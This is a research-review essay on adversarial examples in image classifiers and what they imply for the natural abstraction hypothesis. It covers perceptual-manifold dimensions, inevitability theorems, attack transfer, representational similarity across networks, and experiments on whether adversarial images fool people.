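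$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\Big\{0,\ \sqrt{d/6} - R_{\text{eff}}\Big\}^2$$

where $R_{\text{eff}}$ is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. Each direction in which the ellipsoid has no extent adds 1/6, the average squared gap between two random numbers from 0 to 1. The other directions add little if the ellipsoid is wide.

At CIFAR-10 size, a 20-dimensional ellipsoid is at a squared distance of about 509. Two random pictures are 512 apart on the same scale, so the ellipsoid is hardly closer than any other picture would be. When it extends in all 3,072 directions, the squared distance falls to about 50 in their simulation. (The formula gives about 11 for the radii they chose, probably because it treats a stretched ellipsoid as a sphere.)

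The model explains the trend better than it explains actual attacks. Under the 8/255 budget, an attacker can move a CIFAR-10 image by a squared distance of at most 3, which is too small to reach even the full-dimensional ellipsoid. Real perceptual manifolds can be much closer than the ellipsoid, and the measured distance approaches zero for the highest-dimensional ones.

### Eighteen networks

If this explanation is right, more robust networks should have lower-dimensional perceptual manifolds, and those manifolds should lie farther from random pictures. Salvatore and colleagues tested both predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks, mostly from RobustBench's list of robust models, and both held. The same trends appeared in a set of ImageNet networks. But even the most robust CIFAR-10 networks had an average participation ratio of about 250, compared with about 10 for photographs.

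They also looked at individual samples:

| Network's robust accuracy | Participation ratios of some classes | What the samples look like |
|---|---|---|
| 43.21% | dog 1,397, frog 3,016 | noise |
| 60.04% | horse 289, dog 307 | a recognisable horse and dog |
| 71.07% | deer 80, dog 133, horse 140 | a recognisable deer, dog and horse |

The recognisable animals are encouraging for defenders of the natural abstraction hypothesis. The sampler starts from static and follows only the network's gradient, yet it produces an image that a person would call a deer. Adversarial training adds no information about deer, but for a few classes it seems to bring the network's concept closer to the human one.

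It works for only a few classes, though. In almost all other cases the samples still look like noise. Even for the most robust networks, the main directions in which the samples vary match those of photographs barely better than chance.

Salvatore and colleagues go further and suggest that networks can't become robust unless their perceptual manifolds shrink towards the dimensions of human ones. This is doubtful as a general rule, because the network in the first row of the table withstands attacks on 43 per cent of test pictures while its set for "frog" still fills nearly the whole space.

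The agreement between dimension and distance is also weaker evidence than it looks. A million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063 at CIFAR-10 size and about 130,800 at ImageNet size, slightly below the true dimensions because the sample is finite. The ordinary networks' figures are almost identical, so the sampler barely had to alter the noise before these networks became confident. Both measurements therefore largely reflect how far the sampler had to move from the noise, and they would probably be correlated even if dimension had no causal role.

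The results don't rule out non-robust features as the cause either. Salvatore and colleagues argue that such features can't be the only cause, because robust networks compress their entire perceptual manifold rather than just ignoring particular patterns. But if a network ignores faint patterns, the sampler has to draw visible ones to make it confident, which would also leave fewer directions in which the samples can vary.

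### Whether a large set means an alien concept

Salvatore and colleagues' comparison with people is uneven because they measured everything the network classifies as a cat, but only natural photographs for people. Those photographs are a small part of what people would accept as a cat, since people also recognise drawings of cats and cats behind a lot of static.

To estimate the effect roughly, suppose that cat photographs have a participation ratio of 10 and their pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25. Blending each photograph equally with random noise raises the ratio to about 54. The ratio is about 150 if the photograph makes up 40 per cent of the blend, and about 560 at 30 per cent. The human set's ratio could therefore be smaller or larger than the best networks' ratio of 250, depending on how faint a cat people can confidently recognise. It still would not match that of ordinary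 networks, because a ratio near 3,000 would require pictures that were about nine-tenths noise.

Another problem is that the thresholds are too high for some networks. Robust networks are typically only 60 to 70 per cent confident about the test pictures they classify correctly, so a threshold of 90 per cent excludes many real photographs of cats from the network's cat set. For CLIP, the threshold is a similarity of 0.6 between picture and text, but real photographs usually score about 0.3 against a prompt such as "an image of a cat", and white noise scores about 0.25. In these cases the perceptual manifold consists of pictures that match the class much more strongly than a typical photograph does, so it is hard to treat its size as the size of the concept. This objection doesn't apply to ordinary classifiers, which are often at least 95 per cent confident about photographs.

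A CIFAR-10 classifier also has to divide its probability among ten classes whatever the picture shows. It has no "none of these" option, and no one trained it to spread its probability evenly when the picture is static. CLIP doesn't have this constraint and its sets are just as large, so the forced choice can't be the full explanation. CLIP's set for random letters is also as large as its set for bedrooms. CLIP presumably has no concept that corresponds to the random letters, so the size of a set must depend mostly on how the network processes pictures in general. The size is therefore not evidence about whether CLIP has a good concept of a bedroom.

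A high-dimensional set can be robust. In the pixel world of Tsipras and colleagues, the robust observer ignores the weak pixels, so the set of pictures it assigns to +1 extends in 10,000 of 10,001 directions. A set can be large because the observer ignores irrelevant detail, as a good concept often requires.

Ordinary networks still confidently classify static that people would reject. This is strong evidence that their concepts differ from human ones away from natural photographs. The concepts may still match on photographs, because a network can draw a boundary in the right place among its training images and in a strange place elsewhere.

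### A boundary that is nearly always right

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied a task where they could check the whole boundary. The data lie on two spheres in 500 dimensions, with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. The network has to tell which sphere a point is on, so the right concept is distance from the centre.

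An ordinary network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million more. Yet an attack that stayed on the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points. For comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart.

A simpler network, which computes a weighted sum of squared coordinates, makes no errors if all 500 of its weights lie between about 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, 325 of the weights were outside this range, but their errors cancelled so well that Gilmer and colleagues estimated an error rate of about $10^{-20}$. They suggest that a network can generalise impressively in this way without learning the task correctly.

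With the larger supply of training data, the same network found a perfect boundary, and attacks became impossible. So here, unlike in the pixel world, a defender can reasonably say that the network was undertrained. But the type of network also mattered, since the ordinary network had the same supply of data and still failed. In another run, Gilmer and colleagues started the simpler network at a perfect solution. Further training kept lowering the average loss, but adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps.

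### Theorems about every classifier

Some researchers have argued that adversarial examples are unavoidable for any classifier. If that were true, vulnerability would not be evidence about a network's concepts, because a classifier with exactly the human concept would be vulnerable too. The proofs use the fact that, in a high-dimensional space, nearly every point is close to the edge of any region that isn't very small.

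For the two spheres, Gilmer and colleagues prove that a classifier with accuracy $p$ on the inner sphere has an average distance to its nearest error of at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1 per cent gives a distance of 0.10. Reducing the error rate to $10^{-20}$ increases the distance only to about 0.41. But the theorem requires some error, and a perfect classifier escapes it. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that yields a nearly perfect robust classifier for these spheres from a modest amount of data.

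Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, don't require any error. They assume instead that a smooth generator produces the pictures from $d$ independent, normally distributed numbers, and that changing those numbers by a distance $t$ changes the picture by at most $Lt$. If no class covers more than half the pictures, the share that a change of length $\eta$ or less can move to another class is at least

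$$1 - \sqrt{\pi/2}\; e^{-(\eta/L)^2/2}$$

For $\eta = 2L$ this is 83 per cent. If the pictures are scaled so that their average length matches the average length of the generator's input, a typical picture has length about $\sqrt{d}$, so the change is relatively small when $d$ is large and $L$ is not. They also prove that two classifiers which agree on almost all pictures share many adversarial examples. Attacks could therefore transfer between networks because the networks give the same answers, whatever features they use.

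Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, assume that each class is spread out over the space of possible pictures. Let $U_c$ be the highest density that class $c$ reaches anywhere, where 1 means perfectly even spreading. If a classifier assigns at most half the space to $c$, then a random picture from that class is either misclassified already or within $\epsilon$ of a wrong answer, with probability at least

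$$1 - U_c\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}$$

With $U_c = 1$, a change of length 1 is enough for 99.97 per cent of pictures. But the guarantee disappears quickly as classes become more concentrated. If each of the 3,072 numbers in a picture could vary over only half its range, $U_c$ would be $2^{3072}$, and the theorem would guarantee nothing for changes shorter than about 18.4, whereas the 8/255 budget allows at most 1.74.

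Real photographs are much more concentrated than that, because neighbouring pixels are similar. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that the complexity of the pictures matters more than the number of pixels. When they enlarged handwritten digits to about the size of CIFAR-10 pictures, the digits were much harder to attack than the CIFAR-10 pictures, although both tasks had ten classes.

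### Errors in random noise

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, connect attacks to a more ordinary weakness. Take a clean picture, add normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each number, and let $\mu$ be the share of noisy versions that a classifier gets wrong. For a linear classifier, the distance from the clean picture to the nearest error is exactly

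$$-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

If the classifier errs on 1 per cent of noisy versions of a picture with $\sigma = 0.1$, the nearest error is at most 0.23 from the clean picture. The noisy versions themselves are typically 5.54 away at CIFAR-10 size, more than 20 times as far. An attacker can therefore look for an error much closer to the clean picture than the noisy versions are.

Real networks aren't linear, but Ford and colleagues found that most of their CIFAR-10 and ImageNet results were close to this formula. Adversarial examples were about as close to the original images as one would expect from the networks' error rates in noise. The paper concludes that no strange property of the decision boundary is needed to explain adversarial examples.

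This helps the defender, because making mistakes on noisy pictures is a much more familiar failing than having an alien concept. It also sets a very high standard, since a linear classifier that withstands every change of length 0.5 must err on fewer than one in about 3.5 million noisy versions of a picture at $\sigma = 0.1$. Training on noise doesn't come close to this. A CIFAR-10 network trained with $\sigma = 0.15$ was right on 99.9 per cent of noisy training pictures but only 77.5 per cent of noisy test pictures.

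Adversarial training reduced errors on noisy images, as expected, but increased some other errors. Under the most severe loss of contrast, accuracy was about 85 per cent for the ordinary network and 55 per cent for the adversarially trained one. People usually recognise things in low contrast, so a network can become more like people in one respect while becoming less like them in another.

### Why human robustness counts against inevitability

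Fawzi and colleagues point out that the theorems covering every classifier apply to people as well as to networks. If a smooth, high-dimensional generator described natural images, some small changes would fool people at any classification task. So if people are robust to small changes, such a generator can't describe natural images.

People seem to be robust, at least to attacks built for networks. This isn't conclusive, since no one can compute gradients through a person's visual system, and small changes that fool people may exist undiscovered. But there are independent reasons to think that photographs don't meet the theorems' conditions. Salvatore and colleagues' own figures of 10 to 20 dimensions suggest that photographs of one class vary in relatively few ways. With a generator of about 20 dimensions and $L = 1$, the 83 per cent guarantee of Fawzi and colleagues would need changes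 nearly half as long as the picture itself, which people would notice.

Existing networks are also far more fragile than the theorems require. For a generator trained on CIFAR-10, Fawzi and colleagues calculated that a change of 10 per cent of a picture's vector length is always enough to fool any classifier on a quarter of pictures. A change of about 0.02 per cent was enough for ordinary networks, and 0.2 per cent for an adversarially trained one. On handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1 per cent of the data and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from the pictures. An actual network with a slightly lower error rate had errors at an average distance of 1.3.

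Adversarial vulnerability may still be inevitable for particular types of network. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) concerns networks with random weights, which haven't learned any concepts. If even these are vulnerable, some of the vulnerability of trained networks may come from their architecture. But this would be a limitation of one way of building classifiers, and people do much better on the same pictures. A defender of the hypothesis therefore can't dismiss adversarial examples by arguing that geometry makes them unavoidable for every mind.

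## Whether different networks converge, and whether robust ones converge more

Attacks transfer between separately trained networks, so the networks must have learned something in common. That supports the natural abstraction hypothesis, but people may not share what the networks learned, which would count against it. Which point matters more depends on how much networks have in common, and on whether they share mostly fragile patterns or mostly robust ones.

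### Shared weaknesses depend on architecture

Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, used transfer to measure how alike 69 image classifiers are. All 69 learned from ImageNet and have similar accuracy, between 79 and 83 per cent. For each pair, Hwang and colleagues took pictures that both networks label correctly, attacked each network within the 8/255 budget, and counted how often the attacked pictures also fooled the other network. If $q_{A \to B}$ is the share of attacks on network $A$ that also fool network $B$, the similarity score is

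$$\ln\Big(100 \times \frac{q_{A \to B} + q_{B \to A}}{2}\Big)$$

The highest possible score is $\ln 100$, or about 4.6. For comparison, they also trained many copies of two architectures: ResNet-50, which is convolutional (it slides small filters across the picture), and ViT-S, a vision transformer. These are the average scores, with the percentage of successful transfers that each implies:

| What differs between the networks | ResNet-50 | ViT-S |
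|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 4.23 (69%) | 4.21 (67%) |
| Settings such as the learning rate | 4.05 (57%) | 4.22 (68%) |
| Training method | 3.27 (26%) | 3.44 (31%) |
| Architecture (all 69 networks) | 2.73 (15%) | 2.73 (15%) |

Two networks with the same architecture share most of their weaknesses, far more than two networks with different architectures typically do. The broad type of network, such as convolutional or transformer, had the largest effect on how many weaknesses were shared. The design of the first layer, which determines how the network initially divides up the pixels, mattered about as much as other basic components.

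This mildly supports the hypothesis. A natural abstraction should not depend on whether a network starts by splitting an image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels or by sliding a small filter across it. If shared weaknesses do depend on such design choices, they look more like by-products of engineering than a rival set of concepts that all learners except people learn from the world.

Low transfer doesn't prove that two networks use different patterns. Nakkiran's experiments showed that an attack can exploit a quirk of one network even when that network has plenty in common with others. The transfer score also counts any wrong answer as a success, so an attack can count as transferring even when the two networks mistake the same dog for different things.

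Networks that share adversarial weaknesses also tend to share ordinary mistakes. Hwang and colleagues averaged the outputs of several networks and found that combining less similar networks removed more errors. Five networks from the same cluster of similar architectures cut the average error rate by 12.6 per cent, and five from different clusters cut it by 14.1 per cent. The difference is small, but it fits the view that attacks exploit what networks normally use to classify pictures.

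Attack transfer is a poor test of whether robust networks converge more. Five adversarially trained ResNet-18s averaged a transfer score of 3.15 on CIFAR-10, well below the 4.2 of retrained ordinary networks. But robust networks also resist attacks aimed directly at them, which lowers their scores however similar they are. If a network withstands 60 per cent of attacks on itself, the other 40 per cent succeed, and even an identical copy would score only $\ln 40$, or about 3.7. A better test would compare the networks' representations.

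### Comparing representations

Researchers usually compare two networks by showing both the same pictures and recording their activations, often in the last layer before the final decision. The most common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), is high when pictures that are alike in one network's representation are also alike in the other's. If $R$ and $R'$ are tables with one row per picture and one column per neuron, each column shifted to have mean zero, then

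$$\text{CKA}(R, R') = \frac{\lVert R'^{\top} R \rVert^2}{\lVert R^{\top} R \rVert\;\lVert R'^{\top} R' \rVert}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1, and rotating or rescaling a representation does not change it. Nearest-neighbour overlap is a more local measure: for each picture, it compares the lists of, say, ten other pictures that each network represents most similarly.

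Both measures can be misleading when features occur together. *A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity* (Jones, 2022) gives the example of one network that detects cats by their ears and another that detects them by their tails. Ears and tails usually appear in the same photographs, so both detectors are active on the same pictures and CKA is high, although the networks use different features.

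Inverted images, which are rebuilt from a network's representation as in Ilyas and colleagues' removal experiment, reveal the difference between the tail network and the ear network. If a researcher starts with a picture of a toucan and adjusts it to match the tail network's representation of a cat, the result is a toucan with a cat's tail, and the ear network detects no ears on it.

### Robust networks look more alike

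Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022), in *If you've trained one you've trained them all*, used this method to compare networks with different architectures. On ImageNet photographs, nine architectures had an average CKA of 0.67. Their similarity was much lower on inverted images, so a large part of the apparent agreement came from features that merely occur together in ordinary photographs.

The more robust a network was, however, the more its representations resembled those of networks of every other architecture, robust or not. Jones and colleagues concluded that robust networks tend towards a "universal set of representations". This became known as the modified universality hypothesis, after an earlier universality hypothesis that all networks trained on a task learn similar features.

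This is close to the best possible result for the natural abstraction hypothesis. It suggests that different architectures learn different fragile patterns, and that once training removes those patterns, what remains is largely common to all of them. Adversarial examples would then show that ordinary networks have learned extra things, but would not be evidence against a shared core.

However, any strict enough constraint makes networks more alike. Networks required to answer "cat" to every picture would agree perfectly but learn nothing. Adversarial training is a far more sensible constraint, and robust networks still classify most pictures correctly, but some of their similarity may come from the shared constraint rather than the structure of the world. One way to test this is to vary the constraint.

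### What networks ignore

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, asked whether two networks ignore the same changes. An invariance is a change to the input that leaves a network's representation as it was. Robustness research normally takes people as the standard, so that a network ought to ignore whatever people can't see. Nanda and colleagues let a second network set the standard:

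1. Take a set of pictures $X$ and a reference network $m_1$.
2. For each picture, start from random static and adjust the pixels until $m_1$ represents the result almost exactly like the original. Call the results $X'$.
3. Show both sets to another network, $m_2$, and compute the CKA between its representations of $X$ and of $X'$.

If $m_2$ ignores everything that $m_1$ ignores, the two sets look the same to it and the score is close to 1. These are results for pairs of ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights. The ranges cover both choices of reference network:

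| Pair of networks | CKA on ordinary pictures | Shared invariance | Shared invariance, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both ordinary | 0.97 | 0.56 to 0.61 | 0.06 to 0.09 |
| Both adversarially trained | 0.94 | 0.93 to 0.94 | 0.08 to 0.10 |
| One of each | 0.54 | 0.41 to 0.51 | 0.05 to 0.07 |

Two networks trained in the standard way look nearly identical when compared on ordinary pictures. But when noise is adjusted so that one network responds to it as it would to a photograph, the other often responds differently, and the two give such images the same label only 35 to 52 per cent of the time. Two adversarially trained networks agree about 90 per cent of the time. Robust networks with different architectures also shared most of their invariances.

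The training doesn't guarantee this agreement. Nanda and colleagues trained the robust networks to ignore changes of length up to 1, but adjusted static is usually much further than that from the photograph it imitates. Learning to ignore small changes seems to have made the networks agree about much larger changes too.

But the agreement depended on how the networks were made robust. Nanda and colleagues compared standard adversarial training with two variants, TRADES and MART, which change the loss function. All three methods produced networks with similar accuracy and robustness. Networks trained with MART, however, had a shared invariance of only about 0.5 with networks trained by either of the other methods, no higher than that between two ordinary networks. Only standard adversarial training and TRADES produced networks that agreed more with each other. If robustness simply uncovered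 the natural features of the data, the choice among three such similar methods shouldn't matter this much.

*Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities* (2022) seems to point the other way, since it reports that networks trained to withstand visibly different kinds of change can end up with similar representations. The results may be compatible, because two networks can have similar representations and still share far fewer invariances. The two ordinary networks in the table scored 0.97 on similarity of representations but only about 0.6 on shared invariance.

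The worst-case column is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. Nanda and colleagues searched for images that $m_1$ represents like the original and $m_2$ represents as differently as possible. They found such images easily even for the two robust networks, whose shared invariance dropped to less than 0.1. They set this measure aside because it is so low for every pair that it can't distinguish between them. But it is the relevant measure if two systems need to share a concept even when an adversary is looking for disagreements, and robustness barely improves it. However, the search didn't limit how far an image could differ from the original, so the images it found are not adversarial examples in the usual sense, and a person might not recognise the original in them either.

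### A re-test with more datasets

*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) repeated the comparison of robust networks using four similarity measures instead of one. It covered up to seven convolutional architectures at several levels of adversarial training, on the full ImageNet, a 100-class version (ImageNet100), and CIFAR-10.

With ordinary pictures as input, more robust networks had more similar representations by all four measures on the full ImageNet. On ImageNet100 and CIFAR-10, only nearest-neighbour overlap rose significantly with robustness. Similarity was high on ImageNet100, even for networks that weren't robust, and much lower on CIFAR-10. With inverted images, similarity rose with robustness on all three datasets. The best-supported conclusion is therefore that robust networks respond to more of the same things in a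 picture. Whether their representations of ordinary photographs also become more alike depends on the dataset.

Klabunde and colleagues also compared the labels the networks gave, which matter more in practice. If networks converge on one set of concepts as they become more robust, they should also agree more often on an image's label. On ordinary images, agreement fell as robustness increased. On inverted images it rose, but not enough for the researchers to call the networks universal.

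The fall in agreement looks worse than it is, because robust networks are also less accurate. Two networks with accuracies $a$ and $b$ must agree on at least $a + b - 1$ of pictures and can agree on at most $1 - |a - b|$. With ordinary training, ResNet-18 is right on 69.8 per cent of ImageNet pictures and the much larger Wide ResNet-50-4 on 77.9 per cent, so their agreement lies between 47.7 and 91.9 per cent. At the highest level of adversarial training, their accuracies are 53.1 and 69.7 per cent, so the range is 22.8 to 83.4 per cent. Relative to the possible range, agreement rose with robustness. Klabunde and colleagues are wary of this result, since the lower limit assumes that the networks never make the same mistake. They also point out that robust networks could agree much more than they do.

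Klabunde and colleagues found almost no sign that the most robust ImageNet networks represent a picture more differently when they disagree about its label. On three of the four measures, the networks' representations were more similar for pictures they labelled differently than for pictures they labelled the same. On the fourth, nearest-neighbour overlap, they were less similar, but by less than one neighbour in ten.

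That leaves the final layer, which turns the representation into a label. Klabunde and colleagues replaced this layer in each robust network with one trained on ordinary ImageNet pictures, and kept the rest of the network unchanged. The modified networks agreed with each other more than either the original robust networks or ordinary ones did, except for some pairs that included the weak ResNet-18. This happened even though the new layers were less accurate, which would normally reduce agreement. The new layers also made the networks somewhat less robust.

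This is a mixed result for the natural abstraction hypothesis. Robust networks seem to be similar in which images they treat as alike, but different in where they place the boundaries between classes. Such differences are unsurprising with a thousand classes, including many breeds of dog, and people also disagree about these boundaries. But if the boundaries vary between networks, the match falls short of the roughly discrete abstractions that Wentworth expects. It fits Maxwell's useful version of the hypothesis better, since several ways of drawing the boundaries may work about equally well.

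### The Platonic representation hypothesis

All these networks learned to label photographs. Huh and colleagues made a bolder claim in 2024, the Platonic representation hypothesis. They proposed that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one learns from pictures and another from text. Within machine learning, this is probably the closest claim to the idea that a wide range of minds will find the same abstractions.

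To test whether different networks converge, researchers give pictures to an image network and their captions to a language model, then compare the two sets of representations. Huh and colleagues found that more capable language models had representations more similar to those of image networks. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue that much of this trend comes from how researchers measure similarity.

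One problem is width, the number of values in a representation. With few pictures and many values, even unrelated representations will appear to match. For two tables of pure random noise, with $n$ pictures and $d$ values for each, CKA comes out at about

$$\frac{d}{n+d}$$

With 1,024 pictures, two representations that have nothing in common would score 0.5 if each has 1,024 values per picture, and 0.89 if each has 8,192. Larger models tend to have wider representations, so their scores rise even if they have learned nothing in common. Width barely affects nearest-neighbour overlap, because two random lists of 10 neighbours out of 1,023 share about 1 per cent of their entries however wide the representations are.

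Depth causes a similar problem. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers to compare, and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so deeper networks are more likely to produce a good match by luck.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the captions, so that each picture is paired with the wrong text, and repeating the whole analysis many times. This shows what scores arise by chance. If 95 per cent of the shuffled scores are no higher than $\tau$, and the real score is $s$, the corrected score is

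$$\max\Big(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\ 0\Big)$$

A CKA of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2, for example.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of image and language models, using 1,024 captioned pictures. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that capable networks converge on which things are close to which, but that there is little evidence of convergence on the overall shape of the representation. Even among close neighbours, distances did not match across networks. A comparison of video networks with language models gave the same pattern, provided the video networks were large enough.

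A correlation of 0.45 isn't negligible, so "little evidence" may be slightly too strong. But the 0.85 only measures how consistently overlap rises with capability, and the overlap itself can still be low.

The correction matters less for the comparisons of robust networks. Klabunde and colleagues used mostly the same architectures at every level of robustness and compared one fixed layer of each, so width and depth can't explain why similarity increased, though they may still have inflated the scores themselves.

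### How networks can agree on photographs and disagree under attack

The forum post *universal dimensions of visual representation* discusses research finding that networks with different architectures and tasks represent natural images along shared dimensions, and calls this "among the strongest evidence yet" for natural abstractions. But even networks that represent photographs identically could represent adversarially perturbed versions of them in completely different ways.

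Suppose the invented measurement Sturdy is again about +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, but the other measurement, Faint, is now exactly one hundredth of Sturdy in every natural photograph. Network A represents a picture by the value of Sturdy, and network B by 100 times the value of Faint. The two representations are identical on natural photographs, so CKA is 1 and each photograph has the same neighbours in both.

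An attacker takes a picture of a typical cat and lowers Faint from 0.01 to −0.01. Network B's value changes from +1 (cat) to −1 (dog), while network A's stays the same. The change to the picture is only a hundredth of the difference between a cat and a dog as network A measures it. No measure based on photographs could have predicted this, because the two properties always vary together in photographs. An inverted image, made by adjusting a picture of a dog until network A's value is +1, does separate them. Only Sturdy changes, so network B still classifies the picture as a dog.

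Nanda and colleagues make the same point in causal terms. They argue that an invariance concerns what happens when someone intervenes on the input, and that we can't learn the effect of an intervention from observations alone. The translation theorem for natural latents has the same limit.

Neighbour lists are an especially loose constraint. They record which of about a thousand photographs are closest to which, but don't cover the space between photographs, where adversarial examples lie. Two networks could have identical lists even if all their distances differed and their class boundaries passed at very different distances from the same picture. So the surviving part of the Platonic hypothesis is compatible with adversarial vulnerability, but does little to explain it away. Results on inverted images are better evidence because they test the networks on pictures that no camera would produce.

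### Convergence on the world or on the data

Networks may be similar only because they were trained on the same dataset. Nanda and colleagues partially tested this by comparing a network trained on CIFAR-10 with one trained on CIFAR-100, which has different classes. They found that adversarial training substantially increased the networks' shared invariances at every layer. The test is only partial because both datasets contain the same kind of photograph in the same tiny format.

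Comparing image networks with language models is a much more demanding test, because a language model trained only on text has never processed a picture. If its neighbour lists increasingly match those of an image network, quirks of the same photographs can't explain the match. But the text comes from people who had already sorted the world into cats, dogs and trucks, and some of the image networks also learned from human labels or captions. The agreement could therefore mean that the world leads different learners to the same groupings, or that both kinds of network picked up the groupings people use. Only the first explanation would support the hypothesis, and image networks trained without labels or captions are a fairer test of it.

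## Comparisons with human and animal perception

Networks trained on human labels may agree with one another only because people taught them the same groupings. To find out whether networks have human concepts, researchers have to compare them with people, and several groups have done this by showing people the pictures that fool networks. If the pictures also fooled people, the case against the natural abstraction hypothesis would lose its main premise, that these pictures change how networks classify them but not how people do.

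People can often guess which label a network gave to an attacked picture, and an attack can make people slightly more likely to choose that label themselves. Neither finding shows that people look at an attacked picture of a cat and see a dog.

### Guessing the network's label

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed 200 people 48 abstract patterns that AlexNet, an image network from 2012, classifies as familiar objects such as bagels and pinwheels. Each pattern came with two labels, AlexNet's and one taken at random from another pattern, and people tried to guess which was AlexNet's. They were right 74 per cent of the time, where chance is 50 per cent. When people chose from all 48 labels at once, AlexNet's label was among their five most popular choices for 63 per cent of the patterns, compared with 10.4 per cent by chance. People agreed with AlexNet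 about as often when they only had to say what each pattern looked like.

People can guess the right label from little information. One pattern is an orange-yellow blob, which suits "bagel" better than "pinwheel" whatever else is in it. Zhou and Firestone tried to rule out such guesses by replacing the random alternative label with AlexNet's second choice, such as "pretzel". People then preferred AlexNet's first choice for 71 per cent of the patterns, down from 94 per cent. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, controlled more of the design, including the images shown and the answers offered, and agreement dropped to near chance. They think people had mostly made educated guesses from superficial features such as colour.

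Most of these patterns aren't adversarial examples in the usual sense either, since nobody made them by slightly altering a picture of something else. The closest were 100 handwritten digits, altered so that a network misclassified them. People had to say which wrong digit the network had chosen, and for 73 per cent of the images they picked it more often than chance (about 11 per cent). But the attack had changed up to 14 per cent of the pixels in an image, and people could still see the original digit.

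The guessing experiments do suggest that a strange label may be the best one available, rather than a sign that the network has a strange concept of, say, a bagel. AlexNet has to give every picture one of its thousand labels, and people under a similar restriction sometimes give the same answers.

### A small bias towards the network's answer

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether an attack changes people's own answers in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They blurred the pictures roughly as the eye does, then designed each attack to fool ten networks at once, because such attacks transfer better. The attacks changed each pixel value by up to 32 out of 255, four times the usual limit. The 38 participants saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashing random patterns, and chose between two classes, such as cat and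 dog or spider and snake.

Any noise can make a picture harder to recognise, so Elsayed and colleagues also showed people pictures with the same perturbation turned upside down. The upside-down version changed a network's answer less than 1.5 per cent of the time, while the original version fooled networks that weren't used to design it on 57 to 89 per cent of pictures. People also made more mistakes with the original version, by 4 to 9 percentage points according to *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), which appears to use the same data.

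In another condition, both available answers were wrong. For example, people might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to call it a cat or a dog. They chose the targeted class more than half the time for all three pairs of classes, so the attack did more than degrade the image.

Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, object that this experiment tests people near the limit of their ability. At such short exposures, people were right about only 75 per cent of unaltered pictures, where chance is 50 per cent. The two classes were also always closely related, so the experiment could not show whether an attack can make people mistake one arbitrary thing for another. Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat-and-dog version with 50 people and no time limit. The error rate was 13.5 per cent with the attack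 and 8.9 per cent with the upside-down control. They concede that the attack may work partly by covering useful parts of the animal.

Their main experiments avoid both the short exposure and the large budget. People saw two altered copies of one picture side by side, for as long as they liked, and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. In the most convincing experiment, the original picture showed neither a cat nor a truck, and one copy was altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". People were asked at different times which copy looked more like a cat and which more like a truck. A general preference for the sharper or cleaner copy can't explain success at both.

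Three such experiments each had about 390 participants and used pixel changes of 2 to 16 out of 255. On average, people followed the attack 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. With a change of 2, they followed it on 52 per cent of trials in the two-target experiment, while a network not used to design the attack followed it on 85.3 per cent. Under the standard model of two-way choices, the attack's signal was about 21 times as strong for the network as for people, relative to the noise in their choices. Inattention may explain some of the difference, but probably not most of it.

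The bias is still some evidence against the claim that people cannot see the patterns networks use. It fits what Springer and colleagues propose, that many non-robust features are fine details of the object itself. People and networks may use some of the same evidence but weight it very differently, like the two observers in the pixel world. However, these attacks had to fool several networks at once, which favours patterns that many networks share. The result may not extend to patterns that only one network uses.

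People made few mistakes naming the object in a single attacked picture, even with a change of 16. The experiments measure a preference between two pictures that both look like the original object, so they don't show that the attack fooled people.

### Whether any attack fools people

Wichmann and Geirhos argue that nobody has found a true adversarial example for human vision. They illustrate what would count as one with a photograph of bananas that ResNet-50 labels a crocodile after each pixel value is changed by at most 1 per cent of its range. Their "crocodile conjecture" is that no change this small would make a person choose "crocodile" over "banana" if they could look straight at the picture for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds.

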